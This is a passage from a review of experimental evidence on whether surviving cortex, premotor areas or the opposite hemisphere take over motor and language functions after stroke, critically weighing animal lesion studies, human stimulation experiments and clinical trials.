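Zeiler, Gibson and colleagues (2013), in *Medial Premotor Cortex Shows a Reduction in Inhibitory Markers and Mediates Recovery*, used permanent lesions. They trained mice to reach through a slit for 60 food pellets a day, and the mice stopped improving after seven to nine days. The researchers then injected a light-sensitive dye and shone a light on the skull for 15 minutes. This clotted the small blood vessels underneath and killed about half a cubic millimetre of tissue in the forelimb area of M1. The success rate of five mice fell, then recovered after five or six days of retraining. Three mice that had the same operation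 without the light lost no skill.

Zeiler and colleagues suspected that the medial premotor area had taken over. This area lies near the midline and sends fibres to the spinal cord, but stimulating it evokes fewer movements than stimulating M1. In five recovered mice, a second stroke in the medial premotor area of the same hemisphere brought the deficit back. In three others, a second stroke in the matching area of the opposite hemisphere did not. Four mice with no M1 stroke also kept their skill after a stroke in the medial premotor area. The researchers conclude that the mice needed this area for reaching only after they had lost the forelimb area of M1.

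The groups were small, and the control lesion was in the opposite hemisphere. A lesion in a non-motor area of the same hemisphere would have been a stricter control. The medial premotor area also overlaps the outer edge of the forelimb area of M1, so the second stroke might have damaged surviving tissue beside the first. The results from mice with only a premotor stroke don't rule this out, because an intact mouse might not need that tissue either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some cortex near the midline had become necessary than that the necessary cortex was premotor alone.

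The mice then recovered a second time, so the medial premotor area was necessary on the day of the second stroke but not permanently. Zeiler and colleagues suggest that another area contributed to this recovery, perhaps the rostral forelimb area, a premotor region further forward. The second stroke may also have helped, since a later experiment from the same laboratory suggests that a stroke in the medial premotor area reopens the sensitive period.

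The researchers also looked for changes in inhibition that might have allowed the takeover. They counted cells containing parvalbumin or one of two similar proteins, each of which marks a type of inhibitory neuron. The medial premotor area had fewer marked cells on the side of the stroke than in the other hemisphere, but only in mice that had both a stroke and retraining, not in those that had only a stroke or only training. The researchers saw no drop beside the infarct or in the rostral forelimb area. Some of the inhibitory cells may have become less active or died.

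Zeiler and colleagues favour the view that weaker inhibition helps an area take over. They did not alter inhibition, so the weaker inhibition might equally be a result of the takeover. In Okabe and colleagues' study, mice needed active parvalbumin interneurons to recover, which is hard to reconcile with this view unless the effect of inhibition depends on the area or the timing.

### Cortex beside the lesion in rats

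Castro-Alamancos and Borrell (1995), in *Functional recovery of forelimb response capacity after forelimb primary motor cortex damage*, found that tissue next to the lesion took over the lost function. They removed the forelimb area of M1 from both hemispheres of rats so that neither side could compensate for the other. The rats' forelimb responses became weak, but recovered when the rats received a pulse of current in the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system, for each response.

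In the recovered rats, microstimulation of a patch of cortex behind and to the side of the missing area moved the forelimb. It did so less in rats that had not recovered, and rats with a larger patch performed better. When the experimenters removed the patch, the impairment returned, whereas the same removal did no harm in normal rats. The patch was therefore not just a by-product of practice, as the larger hand areas in Nudo's monkeys may have been. Leyton and Sherrington had looked for such a relapse in apes and not found it. Because the rats had an unusually strong incentive to use the limb, the experiment shows that neighbouring cortex can support recovery, but not how much it contributes to spontaneous recovery.

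### The rest of M1 in macaques

Monkeys have a more human-like hand and corticospinal tract. In *Mechanisms of recovery of dexterity following unilateral lesion of the sensorimotor cortex*, Liu and Rouiller (1999) trained two macaques to pick up food between thumb and index finger, then injected ibotenic acid into the M1 area for the preferred hand. The acid also spread into the neighbouring area that receives touch signals from the hand. The monkeys lost all dexterity in that hand for one to two months. Over the next three to four months, they improved to 30 per cent of their score before the injection.

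Nine months after the lesion, stimulating M1 in either hemisphere did not visibly move the recovered hand. Silencing M1 with muscimol did not change the monkeys' scores, but silencing the dorsal and ventral premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere abolished the dexterity they had regained.

Makin and Krakauer call this kind of experiment perhaps the strongest evidence against reorganisation. They argue that if cortex beside the lesion had become hand cortex, silencing the rest of M1 should have brought the deficit back. Instead, the monkeys relied on premotor areas that already had a hand representation. The experiment cannot show whether M1 contributes to recovery when part of its hand area survives, because the two monkeys had almost none of that area left, and Makin and Krakauer themselves describe the lesions as total for it.

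*Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion* provides that evidence. Hoogewoud and colleagues silenced areas in five more macaques and reanalysed the two from 1999. The earlier analysis counted all the pellets a monkey took in a minute. The new one separated vertical slots from the harder horizontal ones and measured contact time, from when a finger first touched a pellet until the monkey lifted it out. They measured it on five slots of each kind, before the injection and 30, 45 and 60 minutes after it. The table lists the monkeys in order of lesion size and shows the slots on which silencing each area affected contact time. The two from 1999 had lesions of 63 and 113 cubic millimetres.

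| M1 lesion (mm³) | Skill regained, vertical / horizontal slots | M1 silenced | Dorsal premotor silenced | Ventral premotor silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100 / 90 per cent | Both | Horizontal | Neither |
| 20 | 87 / 91 per cent | Both | Both | Both, but at one time point |
| 20 | 94 / 36 per cent | Both | Both | Both |
| 42 | 84 / 60 per cent | Both | Both | Neither |
| 63 | 46 / 29 per cent | Horizontal | Horizontal, with ventral premotor | Horizontal, with dorsal premotor |
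| 78 | 77 / 77 per cent | Vertical | Vertical | Not tested |
| 113 | 59 / 9 per cent | Horizontal | Horizontal | Horizontal |

Silencing M1 had some effect in all seven monkeys, and it affected both kinds of slot in the four with the smallest lesions. The claim that the rest of M1 contributes nothing is therefore wrong as a general statement. The evidence is weaker for the two monkeys from 1999. Their contact times changed only on horizontal slots, where they had regained little skill. Each session was also long and tiring, and contact times sometimes changed slightly even in the good hand, which the injections should hardly have affected.

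These results do not show that the rest of M1 took over anything. In the five newer monkeys, the experimenters injected muscimol into patches of M1 where stimulation still moved the hand. Silencing the M1 hand area also makes intact monkeys clumsy, so these patches may have kept the function they had before the first lesion. The M1 results are therefore consistent with Makin and Krakauer's broader argument that recovery relies on circuits that already served the hand. The dorsal premotor result is better evidence of takeover, because silencing that area had not impaired dexterity in intact monkeys.

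Hoogewoud and colleagues think that monkeys depend more on premotor cortex after larger lesions. The 1999 scores support this, but the table supports it less clearly, because silencing dorsal premotor cortex also affected only one kind of slot in the monkeys with large lesions. If an animal can barely pick up a pellet, silencing an area it depends on may have little measurable effect.

The premotor effect is unlikely to have come from muscimol leaking into M1, because the drug spreads only one to two millimetres and most of the premotor injections were at least two to three millimetres from the original M1 hand area. A false negative is a greater concern for ventral premotor cortex, which was hard to reach and received less of the drug in some monkeys. The experimenters also silenced each area only once per animal, to limit needle damage to the cortex.

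### Early and late substitutes

Hoogewoud and colleagues tested their monkeys months after the lesion, when the animals had stopped improving. Murata and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal plasticity involved in recovery from manual dexterity deficit*, tested monkeys at different stages of recovery. They used ibotenic acid to destroy the finger area of M1 in rhesus macaques, which left the opposite hand limp. According to RIKEN's *Remapping the damaged brain* (2015), the monkeys then practised for 30 minutes a day, taking pieces of potato through a small opening with thumb and index finger. After 29 days they performed almost as well as before the injury.

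PET scans showed increased activity in the ventral premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere early in recovery. Later, activity in M1 around the lesion became more closely linked to activity at the lesion site. Murata and colleagues then silenced these areas with muscimol to check whether the monkeys needed them. Early in recovery, silencing ventral premotor cortex impaired the precision grip, even when they silenced only parts of it that the same monkeys had not needed for hand movements before the lesion.

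Before the lesion, silencing the part of M1 that would later border it impaired several kinds of grip. Late in recovery, silencing the same area impaired only the precision grip. The area may have stopped contributing to the other grips to concentrate on the skill the monkeys had lost, and such a decline in an old function would support a claim of takeover. But it may already have contributed to the precision grip before the lesion. In that case its role narrowed without it acquiring a new one, and other areas must have come to control the remaining grips.

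This timetable may help explain why silencing ventral premotor cortex had so little effect in some monkeys that Hoogewoud and colleagues tested late. The timetable does not hold for every injury. In *Time-dependent central compensatory mechanisms of finger dexterity after spinal cord injury*, Nishimura, Onoe and colleagues (2007) made a cut in the necks of macaques that severed the direct path from the cortex to the hand's motor neurons but left the cortex intact. The monkeys regained their finger dexterity within a few months. Scans and muscimol injections suggested that early recovery involved M1 in both hemispheres, and that later recovery involved a larger part of M1 on the side opposite the injury and premotor cortex in both hemispheres.

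The order may be opposite after the two injuries because the most direct surviving route contributes first. After a spinal injury, M1 is intact and can immediately use whatever paths remain. After an M1 lesion, the surrounding cortex may be depressed for a while, and premotor cortex may have to do more until the surrounding cortex recovers. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. An experimenter could raise the excitability of the cortex around a fresh M1 lesion and see whether the monkey then depends less on premotor cortex.

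### When the substitute is in the other hemisphere

The region that takes over can also differ between animals with similar injuries. In *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques*, Kato, Yamada and colleagues (2020) induced infarcts in the left internal capsule of two macaques. The infarcts damaged the fibres from M1 but spared the cortex. The first monkey's infarct occupied 38 cubic millimetres of the capsule, while the second's occupied 118 and destroyed most of the region that carries fibres from the M1 hand area.

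Both monkeys lost the precision grip in the right hand for about a month. The first stopped improving after 60 days, when it used the precision grip 91 per cent as often as before. The second stopped improving after 100 days, at 64 per cent. Kato and colleagues shone near-infrared light into the brain to measure changes in blood oxygen while the monkeys picked up food. The response to right-hand movements had increased most in the ventral premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere in the first monkey and of the opposite hemisphere in the second.

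Five to seven months after the infarcts, the researchers silenced these areas. In the first monkey, silencing ventral premotor cortex on the damaged side made the right hand worse at taking pellets from wells 10 or 11 millimetres wide, but not from wells 20 millimetres wide. In the second monkey, silencing ventral premotor cortex on the side opposite the damage impaired the right hand, while silencing it on the damaged side caused only a slight decline, which could have been due to chance. Injections without the drug had no such effects, and the left hand kept its skill throughout.

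Activity had also increased on the second monkey's damaged side, though much less, but the monkey did not clearly need that area. Increased activity alone therefore does not show that an area is needed, though the scans were still a useful guide to where to inject.

The study had only two monkeys, so infarct size is just one possible reason for the difference. The researchers never silenced the opposite hemisphere in the first monkey, so that monkey may have needed both sides. They also tested the monkeys on different tasks, because the second would not do the well task in the chair after an injection. They did not silence these areas before the infarcts, so the results show which areas the monkeys needed after recovery but not whether they had already needed them before the injury.

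### Why the substitute varies

A substitute area can move the hand only if it has a route to the hand's motor neurons. Hoogewoud and colleagues point out that in intact monkeys premotor cortex influences the hand largely through M1. Premotor cortex's own spinal fibres end mainly in the upper part of the neck, above the segments that contain the hand's motor neurons. If part of the M1 hand area survives, premotor cortex may continue to work through it, so that the two areas form one route rather than two separate substitutes. Silencing either area would then disrupt the grip, which could explain why most of the macaques seemed to need both.

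A large M1 lesion destroys this route, so premotor cortex must rely on its own spinal fibres, perhaps with new branches that reach the hand's motor neurons, or on relays in the brainstem and upper neck. These routes are less direct, which may be why the two monkeys from 1999 regained so little. An infarct in the internal capsule can also cut the premotor fibres, and then the opposite hemisphere may have the best remaining connections to the hand.

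Some of the variation comes from how the experiments were done. If Kato and colleagues had tested their first monkey with only the widest well, it would have seemed not to need ventral premotor cortex. Researchers can also identify a substitute only among the areas they test. In Hoogewoud and colleagues' monkeys, the opening in the skull gave access to M1 and the outer premotor areas of one hemisphere, but not to the supplementary motor area, which other work has linked to recovery. An area that looks like the substitute may be one of several. Silencing it may cause a relapse even if it can't produce the skill on its own.

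### Magnetic pulses in patients

Researchers cannot inject muscimol into a patient's cortex for such a test, but a magnetic pulse through the scalp can disturb an area for a fraction of a second. In 2004 Fridman and colleagues used this method in a small group of patients who had recovered well from strokes below the cortex. A pulse over the dorsal premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere delayed the weak hand's response to a signal, but did not delay responses in healthy controls.

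This agrees with the macaque results but is a weaker test. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers cannot show how a particular patient would have responded before the stroke, and a pulse over premotor cortex may also affect nearby M1. A slower response is also a much smaller deficit than losing a precision grip. The patients evidently used premotor cortex to start the movement promptly, but they could still move the hand, so the pulses do not show that they would have lost the recovered skill without premotor cortex. Other researchers have obtained similar delays with pulses over the opposite hemisphere, and Kato and colleagues cite evidence that patients with severe damage may rely on that hemisphere more.

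## Whether the opposite hemisphere helps or hinders

When stroke patients move the weak hand, brain scans often show unusual activity in the undamaged hemisphere. In a healthy person, moving the right hand mainly activates the left hemisphere, but after a stroke in the left hemisphere it may activate both. *Role of the Contralesional vs. Ipsilesional Hemisphere in Stroke Recovery* (Dodd, Nair and Prabhakaran, 2017) reviews many studies in which patients with more activity on the undamaged side had recovered less well. In most patients who recovered well, activity had shifted back towards the damaged hemisphere.

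This correlation does not show that the extra activity is harmful. A large stroke could both cause a poor recovery and force the patient to rely on the undamaged hemisphere, much as people with the worst leg injuries are the most likely to use crutches. Brancaccio, Tabarelli and Belardinelli (2022), in *A New Framework to Interpret Individual Inter-Hemispheric Compensatory Communication after Stroke*, argue that researchers have often overlooked this and called a pattern harmful when it may be the best a badly damaged brain can manage.

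Some of the activity in the undamaged hemisphere may come from controlling the good hand, since many patients make mirror movements, in which the good hand moves along with the weak one. Effort may also contribute. In healthy people, difficult hand movements activate the hemisphere on the same side as the hand more than easy ones do, and even a simple movement may be difficult for a patient.

### Three accounts of the extra activity

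According to the competition account, each hemisphere normally inhibits the other. A stroke weakens the damaged hemisphere's inhibition of the undamaged one, which becomes overactive and suppresses the surviving tissue on the damaged side. This suppression adds to the impairment caused by the lost tissue.

According to the takeover account, the same activity is a sign that the undamaged hemisphere is helping to move the weak hand, as it did in Kato and colleagues' macaque with the larger infarct.

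In 2014 Di Pino and colleagues combined the two views in a model that depends on structural reserve, meaning how much of the motor areas and corticospinal tract still works on the damaged side. If the reserve is large, the damaged hemisphere can recover by itself, and interference from the opposite hemisphere holds it back. If the reserve is small, the patient needs the opposite hemisphere to recover. Researchers have applied similar ideas to the right hemisphere's role in language after left-sided strokes.

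The accounts make different predictions about what happens to the weak hand when an experimenter silences the undamaged hemisphere.

| Account | Large reserve on the damaged side | Small reserve on the damaged side |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Improves | Improves, if enough tissue survives to benefit |
| Takeover | Little change, or gets worse | Gets worse |
| Structural reserve | Improves | Gets worse |

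The reserve model is testable only if researchers set the dividing line between large and small reserves in advance. If they decide afterwards which patients had a large reserve, the model can fit almost any result. Cleveland Clinic's *Chronic Stroke Patients Can Be Stratified* (2021) describes a study that proposed such a line, based on the level of arm impairment at which the relationship between impairment and inhibition changed.

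### How researchers measure inhibition between the hemispheres

Interhemispheric inhibition is the suppression of one hemisphere's motor output by activity in the other. The signals cross through the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. In *Combining robotic training and inactivation of the healthy hemisphere*, Spalletti, Alia and colleagues (2017) point out that almost all these fibres are excitatory. They inhibit the other side indirectly, by exciting inhibitory neurons there.

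To measure this inhibition in a patient, researchers place one magnetic coil over each M1. A pulse over the damaged side makes a muscle in the weak hand twitch. If a pulse over the undamaged side comes ten milliseconds earlier, the twitch is smaller. Researchers divide the size of the twitch with the earlier pulse by its size without it. If the twitch measures 0.5 millivolts with the earlier pulse and 1 millivolt without it, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no inhibition. In the last fraction of a second before healthy people move a finger, the ratio rises towards 1 or beyond, which means the inhibition lifts.

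In *Influence of interhemispheric interactions on motor function in chronic stroke*, Murase, Duque and colleagues (2004) used this method in nine patients whose strokes were not recent. The inhibition from the undamaged hemisphere did not lift before the weak hand moved. It persisted most in patients with the weakest hands and the poorest finger tapping. In *Models to Tailor Brain Stimulation Therapies in Stroke*, Plow, Sankarasubramanian and colleagues (2016) describe this result as one of the main foundations of brain stimulation therapy for stroke.

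This evidence came from only nine patients, all of whom had recovered enough to move a finger on cue, so it is weak evidence about severe strokes. Each patient also took the test at only one stage, long after the stroke, so the results can't show whether persistent inhibition weakened the hand or a weak, little-used hand led to persistent inhibition.

### Evidence from mice that it hinders

Spalletti and colleagues measured the inhibition more directly in mice and then removed its source. They destroyed the main forelimb area of M1 on one side, then stimulated the premotor area of the undamaged hemisphere with light while recording from the matching area on the damaged side. A month after the stroke, the initial excitation was weaker than in uninjured mice, and the inhibition that followed was stronger. At five days, the inhibition only tended to be stronger.

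In other mice, Spalletti and colleagues used a botulinum toxin to silence the forelimb motor cortex of the undamaged hemisphere for at least ten days. For about three weeks, five mice that received only the toxin placed the weak paw more accurately on a wire grid than untreated mice did, but the advantage had faded by day 30. Robot-guided training alone improved only the pulling movement that the mice had practised. Mice that had both treatments did better on the grid and used their two forelimbs more evenly when they reared up. In a subgroup that the researchers followed, these gains lasted at least ten days after training ended.

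Five mice with the combined treatment also reached for pellets as successfully as before the stroke, and the path, speed and smoothness of the reach returned close to their original values. This is good evidence of restitution. However, the comparison group for the reaching test received no treatment, so the test does not show how much the toxin added to the effect of the training.

The toxin may also have helped in a way unrelated to inhibition. In uninjured mice it made the opposite paw clumsy for some days. After a stroke, it would therefore have weakened the good paw and encouraged the mice to use the impaired one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking only the fibres that cross to the damaged side, leaving the good paw unaffected.

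Bice, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Homotopic contralesional excitation suppresses spontaneous circuit repair*, excited the undamaged hemisphere instead. They gave mice a stroke that destroyed the forepaw area of the left somatosensory cortex. From the next day, they stimulated the matching area on the right with light for three minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. By then, electrical stimulation of the affected paw produced a detectable response in the damaged hemisphere of 8 of 10 mice that had not received the light and 10 of 15 that had. The response had returned almost to its original strength in the mice that had not received the light, but was still 60 per cent weaker than before the stroke in those that had.

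The behavioural result is less secure. After four weeks, the stimulated mice still favoured the good paw significantly more than before the stroke, and the unstimulated mice did not. But a significant change in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, especially when that group had more mice. The light also enlarged the brain's response to the good paw, which might have led the mice to use that paw more without making the other any worse. Bice and colleagues have shown that artificially exciting the undamaged side can hold back remapping, but not that its natural activity after a stroke does so.

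### Evidence that it helps

The best-known evidence for takeover in patients comes from a 2002 experiment by Johansen-Berg and colleagues. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the premotor cortex of the undamaged hemisphere while patients responded to a signal with the weak hand. Brancaccio and colleagues report that the patients' responses slowed by 12 per cent, while those of healthy people did not slow. The most impaired patients slowed the most. This fits both the takeover account and the reserve model, and is the opposite of what the competition model predicts.

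The reserve model fits some results better than others. Dodd and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohapatra and colleagues in which inhibiting the undamaged M1 slowed reaching in 12 patients with severe arm weakness, as the model predicts. But when Lotze and colleagues disrupted the undamaged hemisphere in patients who had recovered well, those patients also made errors of timing and accuracy in a complicated finger sequence. This is harder to reconcile with the model, because these patients should have had a large reserve. The task's difficulty may explain the result, since healthy people also use both hemispheres more for difficult movements.

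Animal experiments allow a more complete test. In 2005, Biernaskie and colleagues silenced the undamaged motor cortex of rats that had regained the use of a forelimb after a large stroke, and the recovery disappeared, according to *Role of primary motor cortex in the control of manual dexterity* (Savidan, Kaeser and colleagues, 2017). But Liu and Rouiller's macaques, whose lesions were small compared with the strokes in these rats, kept their recovered skill when the experimenters silenced the opposite M1.

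Savidan and colleagues got a stronger test by accident in another macaque. They had destroyed the hand area of its left M1, and its right hand had partly recovered over five months. They then tried to silence the right M1 for a few hours with muscimol, but the solution was five times too concentrated and permanently destroyed the tissue. The left hand became clumsy, much as the right hand had after the first lesion, but the right hand kept the skill it had regained, both on the slotted board and on a second board with round wells of four sizes. Leyton and Sherrington, among others, had seen the same outcome after successive lesions, but they had observed the animals' behavior without scoring their dexterity.

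This counts against takeover by the opposite M1, at least late in recovery and after a lesion confined to the hand area. It also fits poorly with the competition account, because destroying a source of harmful inhibition should have improved the right hand, which did not improve significantly. But the monkey had stopped improving by then, and the inhibition might have mattered earlier. The evidence also comes from only one monkey, and the lesion spared the premotor cortex of its right hemisphere, the area that Kato and colleagues' macaque needed.

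### A pathway that switched from inhibition to excitation

Mitsuhashi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, in *Stage-dependent role of interhemispheric pathway for motor recovery in primates* (2024), tested communication between the hemispheres early in recovery. They studied two macaques with a spinal injury rather than a stroke. A cut on the right side of the spinal cord, in the neck, severed the left hemisphere's main route to the right hand, but both hemispheres remained intact. The right hemisphere, on the same side as the weak hand, was roughly comparable to a stroke patient's undamaged hemisphere.

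Before the injury, the researchers had used two viruses to put an artificial receptor into only the neurons that run from the left premotor cortex to the right. A drug could then temporarily block this pathway without silencing the rest of either area. In the uninjured monkeys, the drug did not significantly affect the precision grip. Between about four and seven weeks after the injury, when the grip was returning, the drug made the monkeys fail more often. They had trouble bringing the thumb into position against the index finger. The effect faded as their grip improved.

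Recordings from the surface of the brain suggest why. In the uninjured animals, blocking the pathway increased slow rhythmic activity in the right premotor cortex, so the pathway normally suppressed this activity. Early in recovery, blocking the pathway reduced the activity, so the pathway was now helping to produce it. Late in recovery, blocking it increased the activity, as it had in the uninjured animals. The drug had no effect on a third injured monkey that lacked the receptor, which makes a side effect unlikely. When the researchers cut part of the corpus callosum between that monkey's premotor areas, the monkey had similar difficulties.

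The experiment shows that the fibres between the hemispheres are not always inhibitory, and that the hemisphere on the same side as the weak hand probably contributes early on. It does not directly test the competition account, because that account concerns signals travelling the other way, from the undamaged hemisphere to the damaged one, and because a spinal injury leaves no damaged cortex to suppress.

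### Inhibition during the first year after a stroke

If inhibition from the undamaged hemisphere makes the hand weak, that inhibition should be abnormal soon after the stroke, when the hand is weakest. Xu and colleagues (2019) checked this by repeating Murase and colleagues' test five times in a year in 21 patients with mild to moderate weakness and 11 healthy people.

For the first three months, the patients' inhibition lifted before movement about as much as in the healthy group. The abnormality that Murase and colleagues had found in chronic patients appeared in these patients only from about six months, by which time their strength, finger control and Fugl-Meyer scores had improved and levelled off. It therefore cannot have caused the original weakness.

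Dodd and colleagues cite a similar result in 46 patients, most with damage below the cortex. Inhibition between their hemispheres stayed stable and symmetrical for the first six months. Brancaccio and colleagues also cite a review of 112 magnetic stimulation studies that found no evidence of the unusual excitability in the undamaged hemisphere that the competition account requires.

In the first two weeks, Xu and colleagues could measure the lifting of inhibition in only 8 of the 21 patients, because a patient who cannot move the finger, or whose muscle does not respond to the pulse, cannot take the test. When they assumed that inhibition did not lift at all in the patients too impaired to test, the difference in how the two groups changed over time was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). So severely affected patients could still have abnormal inhibition from the start.

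The study also found no significant correlation between inhibition and hand function at either stage, but it was too small to rule one out. In the first three months, patients whose inhibition lifted more tended to have better Fugl-Meyer scores. The correlation was 0.47 (95 per cent range −0.03 to 0.78), which is consistent with a substantial relationship in the direction expected if the hemispheres compete.

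Patients whose inhibition became more abnormal over the year tended to regain less ability to move one finger without the others, a clear correlation (−0.73). Xu and colleagues regard the late abnormality as a marker of incomplete recovery. It may arise, for example, because patients stop using the hand for delicate work or come to depend on other pathways. The correlation also fits a weaker form of the competition account, in which inhibition does not cause the initial weakness but later limits finger control. Spalletti and colleagues' results in mice leave this possibility open too, because the inhibition was clearly abnormal at a month but not at five days. Researchers could test it by reducing the inhibition in patients after six months and measuring finger control as well as strength.

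### Trials of brain stimulation

Researchers began treating patients before they had such evidence. Xu and colleagues count 45 trials published between 2005 and 2016 that used weak direct current to reduce brain activity, usually in the opposite hemisphere to help the damaged one. Other trials used repetitive magnetic stimulation, which tends to make the cortex less excitable when the pulses come about once a second. Dodd and colleagues describe several small trials, including one with eight patients, in which patients improved after this treatment, and a further trial in which four weeks of it made no significant difference.

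*Randomized sham-controlled trial of navigated repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for motor recovery* (Harvey, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reported the results of NICHE, a much larger trial. At 12 US centres, 199 patients who had had a stroke 3 to 12 months earlier attended 18 sessions over six weeks. In each session, 132 received one pulse per second over the undamaged M1, and 67 received sham stimulation that avoided the motor cortex. Everyone then had an hour of arm therapy. Six months after treatment ended, 67 per cent of the stimulated patients and 65 per cent of the sham group had gained at least 5 points on the arm section of the Fugl-Meyer scale.

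With groups of this size, the 95 per cent range for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the sham to 16 in favour of the real treatment, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

The TRANSPORT2 trial tested a way to rebalance both hemispheres at once, with one electrode over the damaged hemisphere meant to excite it and another over the undamaged hemisphere meant to inhibit it. Schlaug, Cassarly and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and efficacy of transcranial direct current stimulation*, enrolled 129 patients at 15 centres, one to six months after a first stroke. They assigned 43 patients each to a current of 2 milliamperes, a current of 4 milliamperes, or a sham that faded in over 30 seconds and then stopped. Patients had ten sessions in two weeks, each with two hours of training with a mitt on the good hand. The current ran for the first half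 hour of each session.

All three groups improved on the Fugl-Meyer scale, by an average of 4.9 points with the sham, 3.9 with the lower current and 5.5 with the higher one. Chance could easily produce these differences (*p* = 0.39). Schlaug and colleagues designed the trial to detect an extra gain of 4.5 points from the current. Their published ranges imply that the higher current added at most about 3 points, so this negative result is more informative than NICHE's.

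The current may never have inhibited the undamaged hemisphere. In *Revisiting interhemispheric imbalance after stroke* (2017), the supposedly inhibitory current did not measurably change the excitability of the motor cortex, while the excitatory kind did. If that was also true in TRANSPORT2, the trial shows that this treatment does not work but is weaker evidence against the theory behind it.

Timing may matter too. Vink, van Lieshout and colleagues, in *Continuous Theta-Burst Stimulation of the Contralesional Primary Motor Cortex* (2023), used rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to inhibit the undamaged M1, starting within three weeks of the stroke. Of the 60 patients, those given the real treatment gained about 10 points more on the Action Research Arm Test by three months than those given a sham. The effect is large, but a trial of this size can easily overestimate it. It is also puzzling,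 because Xu and colleagues found normal inhibition at this stage in the patients they could test. The treatment may have worked another way, for example by changing the excitability of both hemispheres during the sensitive period.

Another possible explanation for the negative trials, according to supporters of the reserve model, is that inhibition helped patients with a large reserve and harmed others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Brancaccio and colleagues describe an experiment in which an inhibitory current over the undamaged side improved the weak arm in mildly impaired patients and made it worse in severely impaired ones. Plow and colleagues add that most strokes in the territory of the middle cerebral artery damage M1 or its fibres to the spinal cord, so many patients may have too little surviving tissue for such treatments to help.

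Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Research progress on the mechanisms and clinical applications of neuromodulation techniques*, still regard excessive inhibition as a major cause of lasting weakness, while acknowledging that the measurements are inconsistent. They recommend inhibiting the undamaged hemisphere when the corticospinal tract is largely intact and exciting it when the tract is badly damaged. A fair test would group patients by tract condition before treatment, then randomly assign the patients in each group to inhibition, excitation or a sham. If the reserve model is right, the best treatment will differ between the groups. If it does not differ, averaging across the groups cannot explain the negative trials.

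### How the undamaged hemisphere could reach the weak hand

To help the weak hand, the undamaged hemisphere needs a route to it. It could act through the corpus callosum on surviving cortex in the damaged hemisphere. This route might explain how premotor cortex in the undamaged hemisphere affects reaction times, but it requires a working connection from the damaged hemisphere to the spinal cord, and a large infarct in the internal capsule may leave none.

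The uncrossed corticospinal fibres are a more direct route, but apparently a weak one. *Identifying the role of the reticulospinal tract for strength and motor recovery* (Akalu, Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Zaaimi and colleagues on monkeys that had recovered from damage to the corticospinal tract on one side. Stimulating the intact tract on the same side as the affected hand produced only weak responses in the forearm and hand muscles.

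Stimulating a bundle that contains fibres of the reticulospinal tract had more effect. This tract runs down the spinal cord from the reticular formation, a network of neurons in the brainstem. It helps control posture and walking, and also reaches the muscles of the arm. In the recovered monkeys, its signals produced larger responses than normal in the motor neurons of the muscles that bend the wrist and fingers. Commands from the undamaged right hemisphere can reach the right hand by this route, bypassing the damaged left hemisphere, because the motor cortex sends fibres to the reticular formation and the reticulospinal tract acts on both sides of the body.

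The anatomy of the reticulospinal tract limits what it can restore. Corticospinal fibres act on small groups of motor neurons, so the cortex can move one finger while the others stay still, whereas reticulospinal fibres act on larger groups and drive several muscles together. This combined contraction is useful for closing the whole hand around a rail or pulling a heavy door, but not for pressing one piano key. Strengthening the tract would make the contraction more forceful but no more selective. If the muscles that bend the fingers benefit most, the patient may also find it easier to grip an object than to let go of it.

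In macaques, Lawrence and Kuypers likewise found that cutting the corticospinal tract abolished fine finger movements, while damaging the reticulospinal tract impaired larger movements of the body and limbs. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues' patients had finger strength no longer significantly below that of healthy people a year after the stroke, but still could not move their fingers as independently. Xu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be greater reliance on the reticular route from the undamaged hemisphere.

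The evidence that patients use this route is mostly indirect. Of the 32 studies Akalu and colleagues found on the reticulospinal tract's role in movement, four in people and seven in animals linked the tract to recovery. Researchers cannot record from it in a patient, so they look for signs of its activity, such as whether a sudden loud noise makes a movement faster or stronger. These signs may show that the tract has become more excitable, but not that the undamaged hemisphere is driving it, because the damaged hemisphere also sends fibres to the reticular formation. A more direct test would be to inhibit the undamaged hemisphere briefly in patients with severe corticospinal damage, and measure grip strength and finger control separately. If these patients depend on the reticulospinal route, their grip should weaken but their finger control should change little, because the route can barely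 support it.

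## Language after damage to the left hemisphere

If surviving cortex can take over lost functions in general, it should be able to take over language as well as movement. In most adults, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, especially Broca's area in the lower frontal lobe and Wernicke's area towards the back of the temporal lobe. A stroke there often causes aphasia, an impairment of language that can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Many patients improve, and the matching areas of the right hemisphere are obvious candidates for taking over the lost functions.

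It is difficult to test whether the right hemisphere takes over language after damage to the left. No laboratory animal has language, so researchers cannot make planned lesions, and they rarely know how a patient's brain processed language before the stroke. Tilton-Bolowsky, Stockbridge and Hillis (2024), in *Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke*, report that nearly all imaging studies of healthy people show some activity in the matching areas on the right during language tasks, though researchers seldom discuss it. These areas may help with tone of voice, the gist of a story or words with several meanings. Activity there after a stroke could therefore be a sign of takeover or a continuation of what those areas did before.

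### Losing speech a second time

In 1877 the London physician Thomas Barlow published a case that looked like a natural second-lesion test. A boy of ten lost his speech and the use of his right side, but was much better within ten days. Almost four months later he lost his speech again, this time with weakness on his left side, and he died within two months. Barlow found damage in Broca's area and the neighbouring motor cortex, and in the matching region of the right hemisphere. According to *Does the right hemisphere take over after damage to Broca's area?* (2003), Barlow was mainly interested in the boy's movements, but later writers cited the case as strong evidence that the right hemisphere can take over speech.

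The hospital notes make the case less convincing. Hellal and Lorch (2007) compared them with the published report in *The validity of Barlow's 1877 case of acquired childhood aphasia*. Barlow wrote that speech had returned by the tenth day, but according to the notes it only began to return then. The boy still got names wrong and did not always seem to understand. The hospital's doctors first saw him after the second attack, so they knew of his recovery only from his mother. Barlow also described the two areas of damage as the same size, but according to the notes one was the size of a shilling and the other the size of a hazelnut.

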